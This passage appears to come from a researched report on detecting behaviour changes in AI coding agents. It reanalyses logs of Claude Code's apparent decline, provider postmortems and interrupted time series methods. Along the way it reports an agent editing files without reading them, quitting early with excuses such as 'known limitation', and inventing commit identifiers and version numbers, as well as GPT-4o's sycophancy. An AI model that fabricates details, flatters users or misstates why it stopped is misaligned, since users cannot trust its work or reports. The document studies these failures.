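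Vanik also estimated how long the model reasoned. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning text on 5 March, and from 12 March the logs contained none, but each block of reasoning still came with a coded field called a signature. Vanik used the signature's length to estimate the length of the text. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first five days of March and 600 from 12 March. The February estimates are more reliable because the text was still available to check them against. The later ones assume that signature length kept the same relation to text length after Anthropic hid the text.

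### Testing the comparison

The rise in unread edits is too large to be sampling noise. The report's figures imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. If the 1,160 edits were independent, the standard error of the 6.2 percent rate would be 0.7 points. Edits in the same session resemble each other, but even if clustering tripled the standard error, as it did in Miller's reading test, the upper end of the 95 percent interval would be only about 10 percent. The early interrupt rate is less certain because it is based on about 15 interrupts.

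The work itself had also changed. Vanik's agents went from about 80 edits a day to more than 900. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more by early March, across ten projects. The report acknowledges that this expansion was deliberate. Subagents made 26 percent of March's API requests. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, a simple count may record an edit without a read, and the report doesn't explain how it handled this. Someone supervising ten sessions may also write shorter prompts and lose patience sooner. These changes could have raised the numbers in the table even if the model and settings had stayed the same. A fairer comparison would take one project, leave out subagents and match the number of sessions running at once.

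The good period is also a poor baseline. Claude Code deletes old logs by default, and Vanik's logs from most of January were gone. Laurenzo and Vanik both remember the agent working well that month, but their recollection can't be checked. The surviving logs from the good period may also be incomplete, because the report says 191,000 lines of code were merged in one weekend of that period, which would be about 165 lines for every edit in the logs.

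February's totals have a similar gap. The report lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 API requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. It then reports that requests rose 80-fold in March and that the equivalent cost rose from $345 to $42,121. These increases probably reflect missing records more than changes in the agent.

The report's most quoted figure is 173 phrase matches from 8 March onward, with none before. The matches come from a script that Vanik wrote to stop the agent from giving up early. Whenever the agent was about to stop, the script searched its last message for phrases such as "known limitation" or "should I continue", and made the agent carry on if it found one. But Vanik had added each phrase after an incident in which the agent used it, so the script was bound to find more matches in the period when those incidents happened. It is also unclear from the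 report when Vanik installed the script or whether it ever searched the older sessions, so the lack of earlier matches may only mean that the script wasn't running yet.

Some of the phrases, including "future work" and "getting long", can appear in reasonable messages. The total is also uncertain, since the matches add up to 149 by category and 176 by day. Searching every stored message from both periods for the same fixed list of phrases would make the counts comparable, especially if someone chose the phrases without knowing which period they came from.

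The report also suggests, on weaker evidence, that Anthropic gave the model less time to reason when its servers were busy. The longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times the length of the shortest before 8 March and 8.8 times afterwards. But the longest median after 8 March comes from only 13 blocks of reasoning, recorded between 1 and 2 a.m., and the next longest from only 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6 again.

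The best evidence that the model changed is the shorter reasoning in February. Even that could partly reflect a different mix of tasks, since subagents doing small jobs would lower the median reasoning length.

### The reply from Claude Code's head

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, replied in the issue and on Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning affected only what users saw, and that someone analyzing local logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. That is a reasonable objection to the March figures, but it doesn't explain the drop by late February, when the logs still contained all the text.

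Cherny pointed to two changes in default settings to explain the earlier drop. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons on each turn instead of using a fixed budget. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. Cherny described both as February changes, but only adaptive thinking came early enough to affect February's logs.

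It isn't clear that either change applied to Vanik. In the same discussion, noxa said the decline occurred with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off, and blamed a hidden limit on subscription plans. If those settings had been in place since early February, neither of Cherny's explanations would account for the decline. But noxa didn't say when the settings were in place, and the report doesn't list the settings used in each session. Two other commenters described the same decline in Claude models outside Claude Code, one of them in GitHub Copilot. That would suggest the cause was the model or how it was served, but they gave only their impressions and shared no logs.

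Later the same day, Cherny gave a different diagnosis after reading five transcripts from another user. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not be responsible. The agent had invented part of a commit identifier, a list of software packages and a version number for the payment company Stripe's API. It had done no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was probably giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated.

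This comparison has an advantage over Vanik's, because the user, the projects and the effort setting were the same for the good turns and the bad ones. But the pattern comes from only five sessions, which a dissatisfied user had picked out. Users reported mixed results from turning adaptive thinking off. One commenter reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts soon posted new failures with it disabled.

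### Anthropic's three changes

Anthropic's public explanation changed during April. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company's executives at first described the changes as responses to complaints about speed and token use, and said the changelog had listed them. On 23 April, Anthropic published its own investigation, which found three mistakes.

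Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium on 4 March (a day later than the date Cherny gave) because some users waited so long for a reply that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company therefore knew that results would be slightly worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind. It announced the change in a dialog and later added reminders that users could raise the setting, but most stayed on medium. It restored the old default on 7 April.

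The second mistake was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. The server caches the processed conversation to avoid processing it all again on each turn, but the cache expires when a session sits idle. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them quicker to resume. The deletion should have happened once, but the bug repeated it on every turn for the rest of the session.

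The agent therefore kept working while losing the record of why it had done things. Anthropic says this caused the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users had described. The deletions also made the server reprocess more of the conversation on each turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

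Different users had different combinations of these problems, which helps explain why the complaints seemed so vague. Users who had set high effort by hand were unaffected by the lower default, and those who finished every session within an hour never encountered the bug. Users who did neither had both problems from 26 March to 7 April. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback.

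### Why internal tests missed the problems

The caching bug got through human and automated code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One experiment changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers could miss it even in the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

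Idle sessions are routine for some users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison had 11 open when he read the report, after closing dozens more that week, and estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session can't detect this kind of bug, however many tasks it has. The developer's fixed set of coding tasks would not have detected it either, unless she left some sessions idle for an hour and then resumed them.

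Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is stronger evidence of cause than anything in the session logs, because Anthropic changed the prompt while keeping the model fixed.

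The size of the effect is much less certain. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of tasks, the margin of error or the results of the other evaluations. It also doesn't say whether the drop was 3 percent or 3 percentage points. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent takes at least 1,000 runs of each version under fairly favorable assumptions. If the company ran twenty evaluations and reported the one that moved, some of the drop could be luck. Finding it in two models makes luck less likely, although both may have been tested on the same tasks. InfoQ reported the result as a 3 percent drop in quality for both models, which is a broader claim than Anthropic made.

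Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version. It also said it would release risky changes gradually. A gradual release can help with measurement as well as safety, because the company can compare users who have the change with users who don't, provided it chooses at random who gets the change first.

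### The dates side by side

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Vanik's surviving logs begin | Vanik |
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 launches with adaptive thinking as the default | Cherny |
| Mid-February | The logged decline begins | Vanik |
| 4 March | Default effort falls to medium (until 7 April) | Anthropic |
| 5–12 March | Claude Code hides reasoning text in stages | Vanik |
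| 26 March | Caching bug begins (until 10 April) | Anthropic |
| 1 April | Vanik's logs end | Vanik |
| 16 April | Length limit added (until 20 April) | Anthropic |

The decline in the logs starts before any of Anthropic's three changes. By late February, the median length of reasoning had fallen by two thirds. The number of files read per edit, which the next section examines week by week, was falling by mid-February. The figures for unread edits are less helpful for dating the decline, because the middle period runs until 7 March and the busy first week of March may dominate it.

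The logs also end before the length limit began, and they include only the first week of the caching bug. The remaining cause, the lower effort default, would not have applied if Vanik really had effort set to its maximum. The dates rule out Anthropic's three causes for the start of the decline, even though the symptoms in the logs are similar and InfoQ wrote that they "align closely" with those causes.

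Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. Vanik's baseline of 2,200 characters ends on 8 February, the day before Cherny says adaptive thinking became the default. Anthropic's report of 23 April doesn't mention it, even though Cherny had told a user that his team was investigating it. The company may have investigated and found nothing wrong, but hasn't said so.

This explanation also calls for caution. A new model arrived at the same time as adaptive thinking, so nobody can separate their effects using the logs. Adaptive thinking is supposed to shorten the reasoning on easy turns, which needn't make the work worse. Vanik's workload was also growing. The developer had the same problem with Opus 5 and her new instruction line, but here at least three things changed and nobody reran the old tasks.

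Anthropic could test its own account further with the feedback that users submit from inside Claude Code, which it holds with dates and session records. None of the three problems in that account was active between 10 and 16 April. If they caused the complaints, reports from sessions in those six days should have fallen, then risen again after the 16th. The company hasn't published the counts, and press coverage can't replace them. Nolan's first article appeared on 14 April, during that gap, but described weeks of earlier frustration.

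Other things may also have changed. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an unsigned blog post, describes another user's log of 119,866 API calls. From 1 February to 5 March, every cached token had a lifetime of one hour. From 8 March, between 83 and 93 percent of the tokens written to the cache had a lifetime of five minutes. This could use up a subscriber's allowance faster, though there is no sign that it made answers worse. The change can be dated this precisely because the API reports the cache lifetime with each response. Changes in how carefully an agent works have to be inferred from its behavior, because the API has no field for them.

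### Outside evidence of a decline

Nolan reported figures from two security companies that seemed to confirm the decline. Dave Kennedy, the head of TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Readers can't tell what fell by 47 percent without knowing the number of tasks, the dates and how the team combined those measures.

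Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Differences this small could easily be noise, though Nolan presents them as a sign of worsening code. OpenAI's models did much better, at about 30 percent, which is a reason to prefer them on this test but not evidence that Claude had declined.

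Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that users had grown used to the tool and started to notice its flaws. Anthropic's findings show that this can't be the whole explanation, but it may account for some of the complaints. It could also affect Vanik's data, since users with higher expectations press Escape more often, though it can't shorten the model's reasoning.

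### Two incidents from 2025

Anthropic had similar problems the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that served the company's models in August and early September. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in the compiler for Google's chips, could make the system drop the most likely next token.

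All three faults were in the serving layer, so an identity test could in principle have found them. But while the routing fault was rare, a check of 15 requests would have had only about an 11 percent chance of including at least one that went to the wrong server. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about.

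On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy.

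The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Going back to the old version showed that the update as a whole was responsible, but not which changes were, because it removed them all at once. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with only some of the changes, and its account gives no results from such an experiment.

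### Reading a provider's report

A provider can establish facts that no outside test can. Vanik could count edits for months without discovering that a piece of code deleted old reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic could identify the version that fixed the problem and explain why it had affected only some users. Such details are also fairly easy to trust because they lead to specific predictions. For example, users who kept their logs could check whether sessions from late March became more repetitive after an hour's break.

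Statements about motives are harder to check. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, but the company told Axios that neither a shortage nor its work on a new model called Mythos was the reason for the lower effort setting. It also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Both statements can be true, since the lower setting makes replies faster and uses fewer tokens. Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe the episode as a set of engineering mistakes. Vanik, who asks in his report for a more expensive plan with guaranteed deep reasoning, also had a reason to describe it as rationing.

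A larger problem for anyone studying drift in general is that providers report only some changes. They tend to write incident reports after many users have complained, so a decline may go unreported if it affects few users or if users blame their own prompts. Improvements may go unreported too. When a provider does publish a report, it decides which causes to include. The number of published reports is therefore a poor measure of how often agents change.

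The developer can still use an incident report to narrow down what happened in her own sessions. If Anthropic announced a bug like the one from March, she would first check whether it could have affected her, given her Claude Code version, her effort setting and how long her sessions had been idle. If the bug affected only resumed sessions, she could compare those with new sessions from the same weeks. If skipped tests rose equally in both, the rise would need another explanation.

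## Interrupted time series

When a provider publishes the date of a change, anyone with logs from before and after that date can test whether the agent's behavior shifted then. Comparing the average before with the average after is a weak test, because the behavior may already have been changing. An interrupted time series analysis uses many measurements from each period to project the earlier trend forward and test whether the later measurements depart from it.

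Health researchers use the design when they can't run a randomized trial. *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research* (Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues, 2002) describes an example. In September 1981, New Hampshire's Medicaid program, which pays for poor patients' health care, stopped reimbursing more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Among 860 patients who took several drugs, the average number of prescriptions had stayed near five a month for most of the previous 20 months. It dropped below three in the first month of the cap and stayed there until the state changed the policy.

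### The regression

The usual analysis, segmented regression, fits one straight line before the event and another after it:

*Y*ₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D*ₜ + *b*₃(*t* − *T*₀)*D*ₜ + *e*ₜ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y*ₜ | The outcome at time *t*, such as the share of tasks in week *t* on which the agent skipped the tests |
| *t*, *T*₀ | Weeks since the series began, and the week of the event |
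| *D*ₜ | 0 before the event, 1 from *T*₀ onward |
| *b*₀ | The level at the start of the series |
| *b*₁ | The change per week before the event |
| *b*₂ | The jump at the event, which is the gap at *T*₀ between the new line and the old line extended |
| *b*₃ | The change in the weekly trend, so that the trend after the event is *b*₁ + *b*₃ |
| *e*ₜ | What the lines leave unexplained in week *t* |

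Extending the old line past the event estimates what would have happened without the event. The estimated effect *k* weeks after the event is therefore *b*₂ + *b*₃*k*. In New Hampshire, *b*₂ was a drop of 2.6 prescriptions, and *b*₃ was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The meaning of *b*₂ depends on how the last term is written. The standard tutorial in epidemiology, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), originally multiplied *D*ₜ by *t* instead of by *t* − *T*₀, which makes *b*₂ the gap between the two lines at the start of the series rather than at the event. The equation above follows the correction published by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020). The two gaps can differ greatly. In a simulated example from *Interrupted Times Series*, a guide to the statistics package marginaleffects,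 the coefficient is −17.6 and the jump at the event is about 1,014. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) shows that both versions fit exactly the same lines, but an analyst who uses the older one has to calculate the jump as *b*₂ + *b*₃*T*₀.

### Ten weeks of reads per edit

The previous section covered the origin and flaws of Vanik's report. The report includes a weekly count of files the agent read per edit.

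| Week of | 26 Jan | 2 Feb | 9 Feb | 16 Feb | 23 Feb | 2 Mar | 9 Mar | 16 Mar | 23 Mar | 30 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 21.8 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort on 4 March and began hiding the model's reasoning the next day, so the natural place for a break is the week of 2 March. That leaves five weeks on each side. The calculations below use logarithms of the ratios, which turn differences into percentage changes. Logarithms also prevent negative predictions, such as the −4.4 reads per edit that a straight line through the first five raw ratios predicts for the week of 2 March.

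| Analysis | Expected without the event | Estimated with it | Change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before and average after | 5.8 | 2.0 | −66% | −86% to −19% |
| Segmented regression | 1.4 | 2.4 | +68% | −35% to +334% |
| Segmented regression without the first week | 2.1 | 2.4 | +13% | −39% to +107% |

The before-and-after comparison attributes the whole decline to the event, although the ratio had already fallen from 21.8 to 3.2 by the week before. Segmented regression accounts for that earlier decline. The ratio fell by about 37 percent a week through February, and continuing at that rate would have brought it to 1.4 in the week of 2 March. The second line starts at 2.4, which is 68 percent higher. The ratio kept falling in March, but more slowly than the February line predicted, so the higher starting point doesn't mean that the agent started reading more.

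That prediction depends heavily on the first week, which covers only three days, from Friday 30 January to Sunday 1 February. The week probably contains fewer than 100 edits, since the ratio averaged only 6.6 over the two weeks from 30 January even though it started at 21.8. Without the first week, the February decline is 23 percent a week, the expected value rises to 2.1, and most of the jump disappears. The slowdown in the decline, *b*₃, is statistically significant only if the first week is included.

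Wagner and colleagues recommend adjusting for an extreme value if the analyst knows its cause or is fairly sure it is a measurement error. Otherwise, the analyst should keep it or report the results both ways. Here, the short week is a reason to suspect an error but doesn't prove one. Weighting each week by its number of edits would be less arbitrary than keeping or dropping the point, but Vanik's report doesn't give weekly edit counts.

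The same pair of lines can also give different estimates of the jump, depending on how time is counted and which formula is used. In their worked example, Wagner and colleagues count the first month after the event as 1 instead of 0, so their *b*₂ is the gap between the lines one period earlier. Counting the ten weeks this way changes the estimate from +68 percent to +17 percent. Someone who used the uncorrected formula, counted weeks from zero and read *b*₂ as the jump would report a fall of 73 percent.

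Ten points are too few to tell whether anything happened in the week of 2 March. The intervals from both segmented analyses include a fall of a third and a doubling. The before-and-after interval excludes zero, but only because that analysis assumes there was no trend. The straight lines may also be the wrong shape. An agent has to read something before most edits, so the ratio might have been leveling off toward a floor. Such a curve would put the later points above the extended February line even without an event.

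### Autocorrelation

The standard errors in such a regression normally assume that the errors *e*ₜ are independent, which weekly errors often aren't. If the developer spends three weeks on a difficult migration, her agent may do badly in all three. This is autocorrelation, and ignoring it usually makes an effect look more certain than it is. If each week's error has a correlation of *ρ* with the previous week's, *n* weeks provide about as much information about an average as

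*n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)

independent weeks. With *ρ* = 0.5, 30 weeks are worth 10, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one the software reports.

The simplest check is to plot the errors in order and look for long runs above or below zero. The Durbin–Watson statistic puts a number on this:

*DW* = Σ(*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁)² / Σ*e*ₜ²

The Durbin–Watson statistic is roughly 2(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between neighboring errors, so a value near 2 suggests no such correlation. It was 2.08 for the final New Hampshire model. It is 2.4 for the ten weeks of reads per edit, but that is little reassurance, because a test on ten points with four fitted coefficients would detect only extreme autocorrelation.

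Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that seasons explain most autocorrelation in health data, so adding the season to the model often removes it. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be the day of the week or the project. If correlation remains, the analyst can estimate it and include it in the model with methods such as Prais regression or ARIMA. Another option is Newey–West standard errors, which leave the two lines unchanged and adjust the uncertainty around them. These corrections all estimate the correlation from the data, so they work poorly on short series.

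### How many points

Wagner and colleagues report a general recommendation of 12 points before the event and 12 after, with at least 100 observations at each point, but note that the 12 isn't based on a power calculation. Two years of monthly data are enough to show seasonal patterns, which matter less for an agent. Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no minimum, because the number depends on how noisy the outcome is and how large an effect the analyst expects. Older data can also mislead the analyst about where the series was heading, if the trend changed before the event for some other reason.

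In the earlier example, the developer has 20 tasks a week and skipped tests drop from 30 to 18 percent. A rough calculation using the formulas in Wang and colleagues gives *b*₂ a standard error of about 7.8 points with 12 weeks on each side, so she would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the 12-point drop. She would need about 40 weeks on each side for an 80 percent chance.

A plain comparison of averages needed ten weeks. Allowing for a trend raises that to 40, because the developer has to estimate both where the old trend was heading and where the new one began. In 40 weeks, Anthropic would almost certainly have changed the model again. She can shorten the wait by running a fixed set of tasks every week, which reduces the noise in each point. If she has good reason to think there was no trend, she can also decide in advance to leave it out of the analysis, but then the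 result depends on that assumption.

### The date and shape of the effect

The date of the event has to come from outside the series, for example from release notes or a version number in the logs. An analyst who picks the week with the biggest drop in the data and then tests for a drop in that week will usually find one.

Vanik's report is ambiguous in this respect. It divides the data at 8 March, partly on the grounds that the software was hiding more than half of the reasoning blocks by then. But it also cites user reports of a decline on that date, and those reports are closely related to the outcome.

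The same reasoning applies to the shape of the effect, which Lopez Bernal and colleagues call the impact model. An event may shift the level, the slope or both, and its effect may be delayed or temporary. They advise choosing the shape beforehand from what is known about the event, because trying several and keeping the best fit raises the risk of mistaking a chance fluctuation for an effect. Their example is Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute risk to the heart falls soon after exposure to smoke ends, so they fitted an immediate change in level. After the ban, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11 percent lower than expected (95 percent interval 7.5 to 13.6).

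Lowering an agent's default effort should change its behavior in the next session, so the series should jump. Turning on automatic memory should have little effect on the first day and more as notes accumulate, so the slope should change. A bug that the provider fixes two weeks later should cause a temporary shift, which a statistical model with one permanent break would underestimate because it would average in the period after the fix.

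Gradual rollouts make the date of a change unclear. Anthropic, for example, took a week to hide all the reasoning text in Vanik's sessions. An analyst can leave out such a transition period or, with enough data, fit a separate line to it. If the developer's logs record the version and settings of every session, she can do better by dating the change from when it reached her, which may be days after the announcement.

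### Searching for an unknown date

If the provider announced nothing, the analyst can use change-point detection to find the date where a break would best fit the data. The simplest version compares the averages before and after each possible date and picks the date that leaves the least unexplained variation. For reads per edit, this is the week of 16 February, whether or not the partial first week is included. But this kind of search always returns a date, even for a steady decline with no break, so the analyst still has to test whether the break is real.

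That test needs a stricter threshold because searching many dates makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance. If the search covers the middle 70 percent of a long series, a difference has to be about 2.9 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5 percent level. Detecting a break of the same size with the same power can take up to 80 percent more data. The estimated size of the break will also tend to be too large, because the search is more likely to pick a date where chance has exaggerated the difference.

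Someone who wants an alarm as new data arrive can use a cumulative sum chart. It adds up how far each day's result lies above its usual level, after subtracting a small allowance:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's deviation in standard deviations and *k* is the allowance, typically 0.5. A second sum tracks deviations below the usual level. The chart raises an alarm when either sum passes a threshold *h*, which happens after a run of slightly bad days but rarely after a single bad day.

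| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 days | 8.4 days |
| 5 | 465 days | 10.4 days |

These are standard textbook values for independent, normally distributed results. With the lower threshold, the developer should expect about two false alarms a year for each measure she tracks, or about 22 a year if she tracks ten unrelated measures. Autocorrelation makes false alarms more frequent, because a few bad days in a row are then common even when nothing has changed.

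An alarm gives the developer a date to investigate. To test it fairly, she needs a different measure or a second set of tasks.

### Comparison series

Even when the date comes from an outside source and there is plenty of data, *b*₂ includes the effect of anything else that happened at the same time. A comparison series can remove much of this extra effect. If other influences affect both series equally, subtracting the jump in the comparison series from the jump in the main one leaves the effect of the event.

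*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) had an unusually good comparison group. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from the start of October, while Australians had to wait until late December. The researchers compared those 11 weeks with 65 weeks before the site began testing the tool, then subtracted Australia's change from the change in the other three countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the two groups having followed parallel trends beforehand, which the researchers checked.

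The median petition grew by 54 words (95 percent interval 47 to 60), from about 110 before the tool. Its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. However, petitions were no more likely to receive a comment within 30 days (a change of −2.5 percentage points, interval −6.4 to 1.3). A second method, which used a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India as the comparison, gave consistent results.

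Corpus and colleagues ran an interrupted time series as a check. They put the break at the start of testing in April 2023 because a break at the full launch would have left a six-month gap in the series. Trends in length, vocabulary and reading level turned upward after the break in the countries with the tool, but not in the comparison countries. This agrees with the main analysis only on direction, because an unknown share of users had the tool during testing.

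The trend in petitions' success also seemed to turn upward after April 2023, but it did so in both groups of countries. Without the comparison, someone looking at the American, British and Canadian series might have concluded that the tool was helping petitions succeed.

The developer could look for a similar accident of timing. If Anthropic lowers the default effort, colleagues who have set their effort by hand keep the old setting, while everyone gets new versions of the harness. Subtracting the change in their agents' behavior from the change in hers would then mostly show the effect of the setting. The comparison would be weaker if she and her colleagues did different kinds of work, or if they shared an instruction file that someone edited in response to the problem.

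### Outcomes that should not move

If no separate comparison group is available, researchers can track another outcome in the same people that the event shouldn't affect. When New Jersey's Medicaid program stopped paying for 141 drugs that officials considered ineffective, researchers also tracked use of insulin, the heart drug digoxin and eye ointments. According to Wagner and colleagues, use of these stayed stable, which made it unlikely that a wider change in Medicaid or its records explained the fall in use of the 141 drugs.

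For an agent, the best candidates are things the user controls, such as the length of the opening request or the share of tasks from each project. If the developer's requests became much shorter in the week the model changed, she can't attribute all of the change in behavior to the model. Measures that depend on both the user and the agent are less useful. Vanik's prompts per session fell from 35.9 to 27.9 after 8 March, but he could have been working differently or giving up on bad sessions sooner.

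The regression can also include measured changes in the work. In a study of infections after Cesarean sections, the model included the monthly number of deliveries and the share of operations that were unplanned. The developer could similarly include the weekly share of hard tasks.

### False event dates

Another check is to repeat the analysis at placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If the estimated effects at those dates are as large as the one at the real date, the method is measuring something other than the event's effect. The before-and-after comparison of reads per edit fails this check because it shows a fall of about 55 percent or more at all nine possible dates. The fall at the week of 2 March is smaller than at any earlier date.

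Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They measured 175 features of grammar and content in 451 million headlines and links from news sites, and tested whether the trend in each changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. The trend changed for 104 features, but 91 of these also showed a significant change after the date of an earlier model, which left only 13. In some cases the earlier model was Gopher, a DeepMind model that the public could never use. They also did not correct for autocorrelation, so with 708 daily averages per feature, ordinary fluctuations could easily have looked significant.

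Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used false dates more systematically. They studied the abstracts of 638,937 preprints on artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, and placed the break at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They weighted each month by its number of papers, used Newey–West standard errors and corrected for testing many features. After the break, abstracts moved toward longer words and simpler sentence structures in all four fields.

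They then moved the break to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. For medicine, they used only 2021 because the series is shorter. The table shows some of the estimated changes in slope, in standard deviations per year.

| Feature and field | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "across", artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 4.80 | 6.10 |
| Em dashes, quantitative biology | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.45 |
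| Depth of sentence structure, statistics | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.78 | −1.69 |
| Syllables per word, statistics | 2.23 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 3.20 | 2.75 |

The real date gave the largest change in 19 of the 20 comparisons, all but the last row. The false dates often gave large changes too, which Hubarava and Ineichen interpret as drift that was already under way. Some of these changes may instead be the effect of ChatGPT's release in 2022. If the refitted models included all the later months, the "after" period for a false date in 2021 would consist mostly of months after the release. Ending the series in October 2022 when testing false dates would avoid this.

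In most rows, the estimates also grow as the date gets later. A real break in late 2022 would produce that pattern, but so could a smoothly accelerating trend. Testing a false date in 2024 would help distinguish the two, because the estimate should shrink again if the break was real. Hubarava and Ineichen don't claim that language models caused the changes, and they mention translation software, editorial practices and fashion as other possible causes.

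Fitting two straight lines can miss a rise that later reverses. In their study, use of the word "delve" rose sharply after 2022 and then receded, so its estimated change in slope was negative and not significant. To catch such cases, they also extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured how far the actual values were from it. By that measure, 174 of 304 combinations of feature and field departed significantly from their earlier trends.

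### Reversals

If an event caused a change, undoing the event should often undo the change. Eleven months after New Hampshire introduced its cap, it replaced the cap with a charge of one dollar per prescription. The average rose from 2.75 to 3.85 prescriptions in a month, then continued rising to about 4.7. For unrelated events to explain both changes, one would have had to coincide with the start of the cap and another with its end.

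A reversal is even stronger evidence when there is a comparison group. Wagner and colleagues describe a study of zomepirac, a painkiller that was sold in the United States for 28 months. The comparison group was doctors who never prescribed it. Among the doctors who did, the market share of similar drugs fell by 8.1 percent when zomepirac arrived and rose by 6.8 percent when it was withdrawn.

In April 2026 Anthropic restored the old default effort and fixed the caching bug, but Vanik's logs end just before these two reversals. Two more months of logs would have shown whether reads per edit recovered, which would be better evidence than any reanalysis of the ten weeks he has.

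Reversals can be harder to interpret for an agent than for a drug. During the decline, the agent may have saved notes about its failures, and the user may have added instructions to compensate. Both remain after the provider restores the old setting, so behavior may end up worse or better than it was originally, even if the new setting caused the whole decline.

### An agent with a change log

The petition, headline and preprint studies measure how AI changed the text people publish, not changes in an AI system. Studies that fit a segmented regression to an agent's behavior are hard to find. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) has many of the elements of such a study. It tracks Zara, an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of Zara's interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

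The code repository supplied the event dates, 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, when the company changed the live agent in ways that could affect its behavior. The repository also supplied false dates, 23 April, 7 July and 9 July, when the provider of Zara's models launched new ones. Zara kept using fixed version names, so these launches should have had no effect unless the provider silently updated the models under those names.

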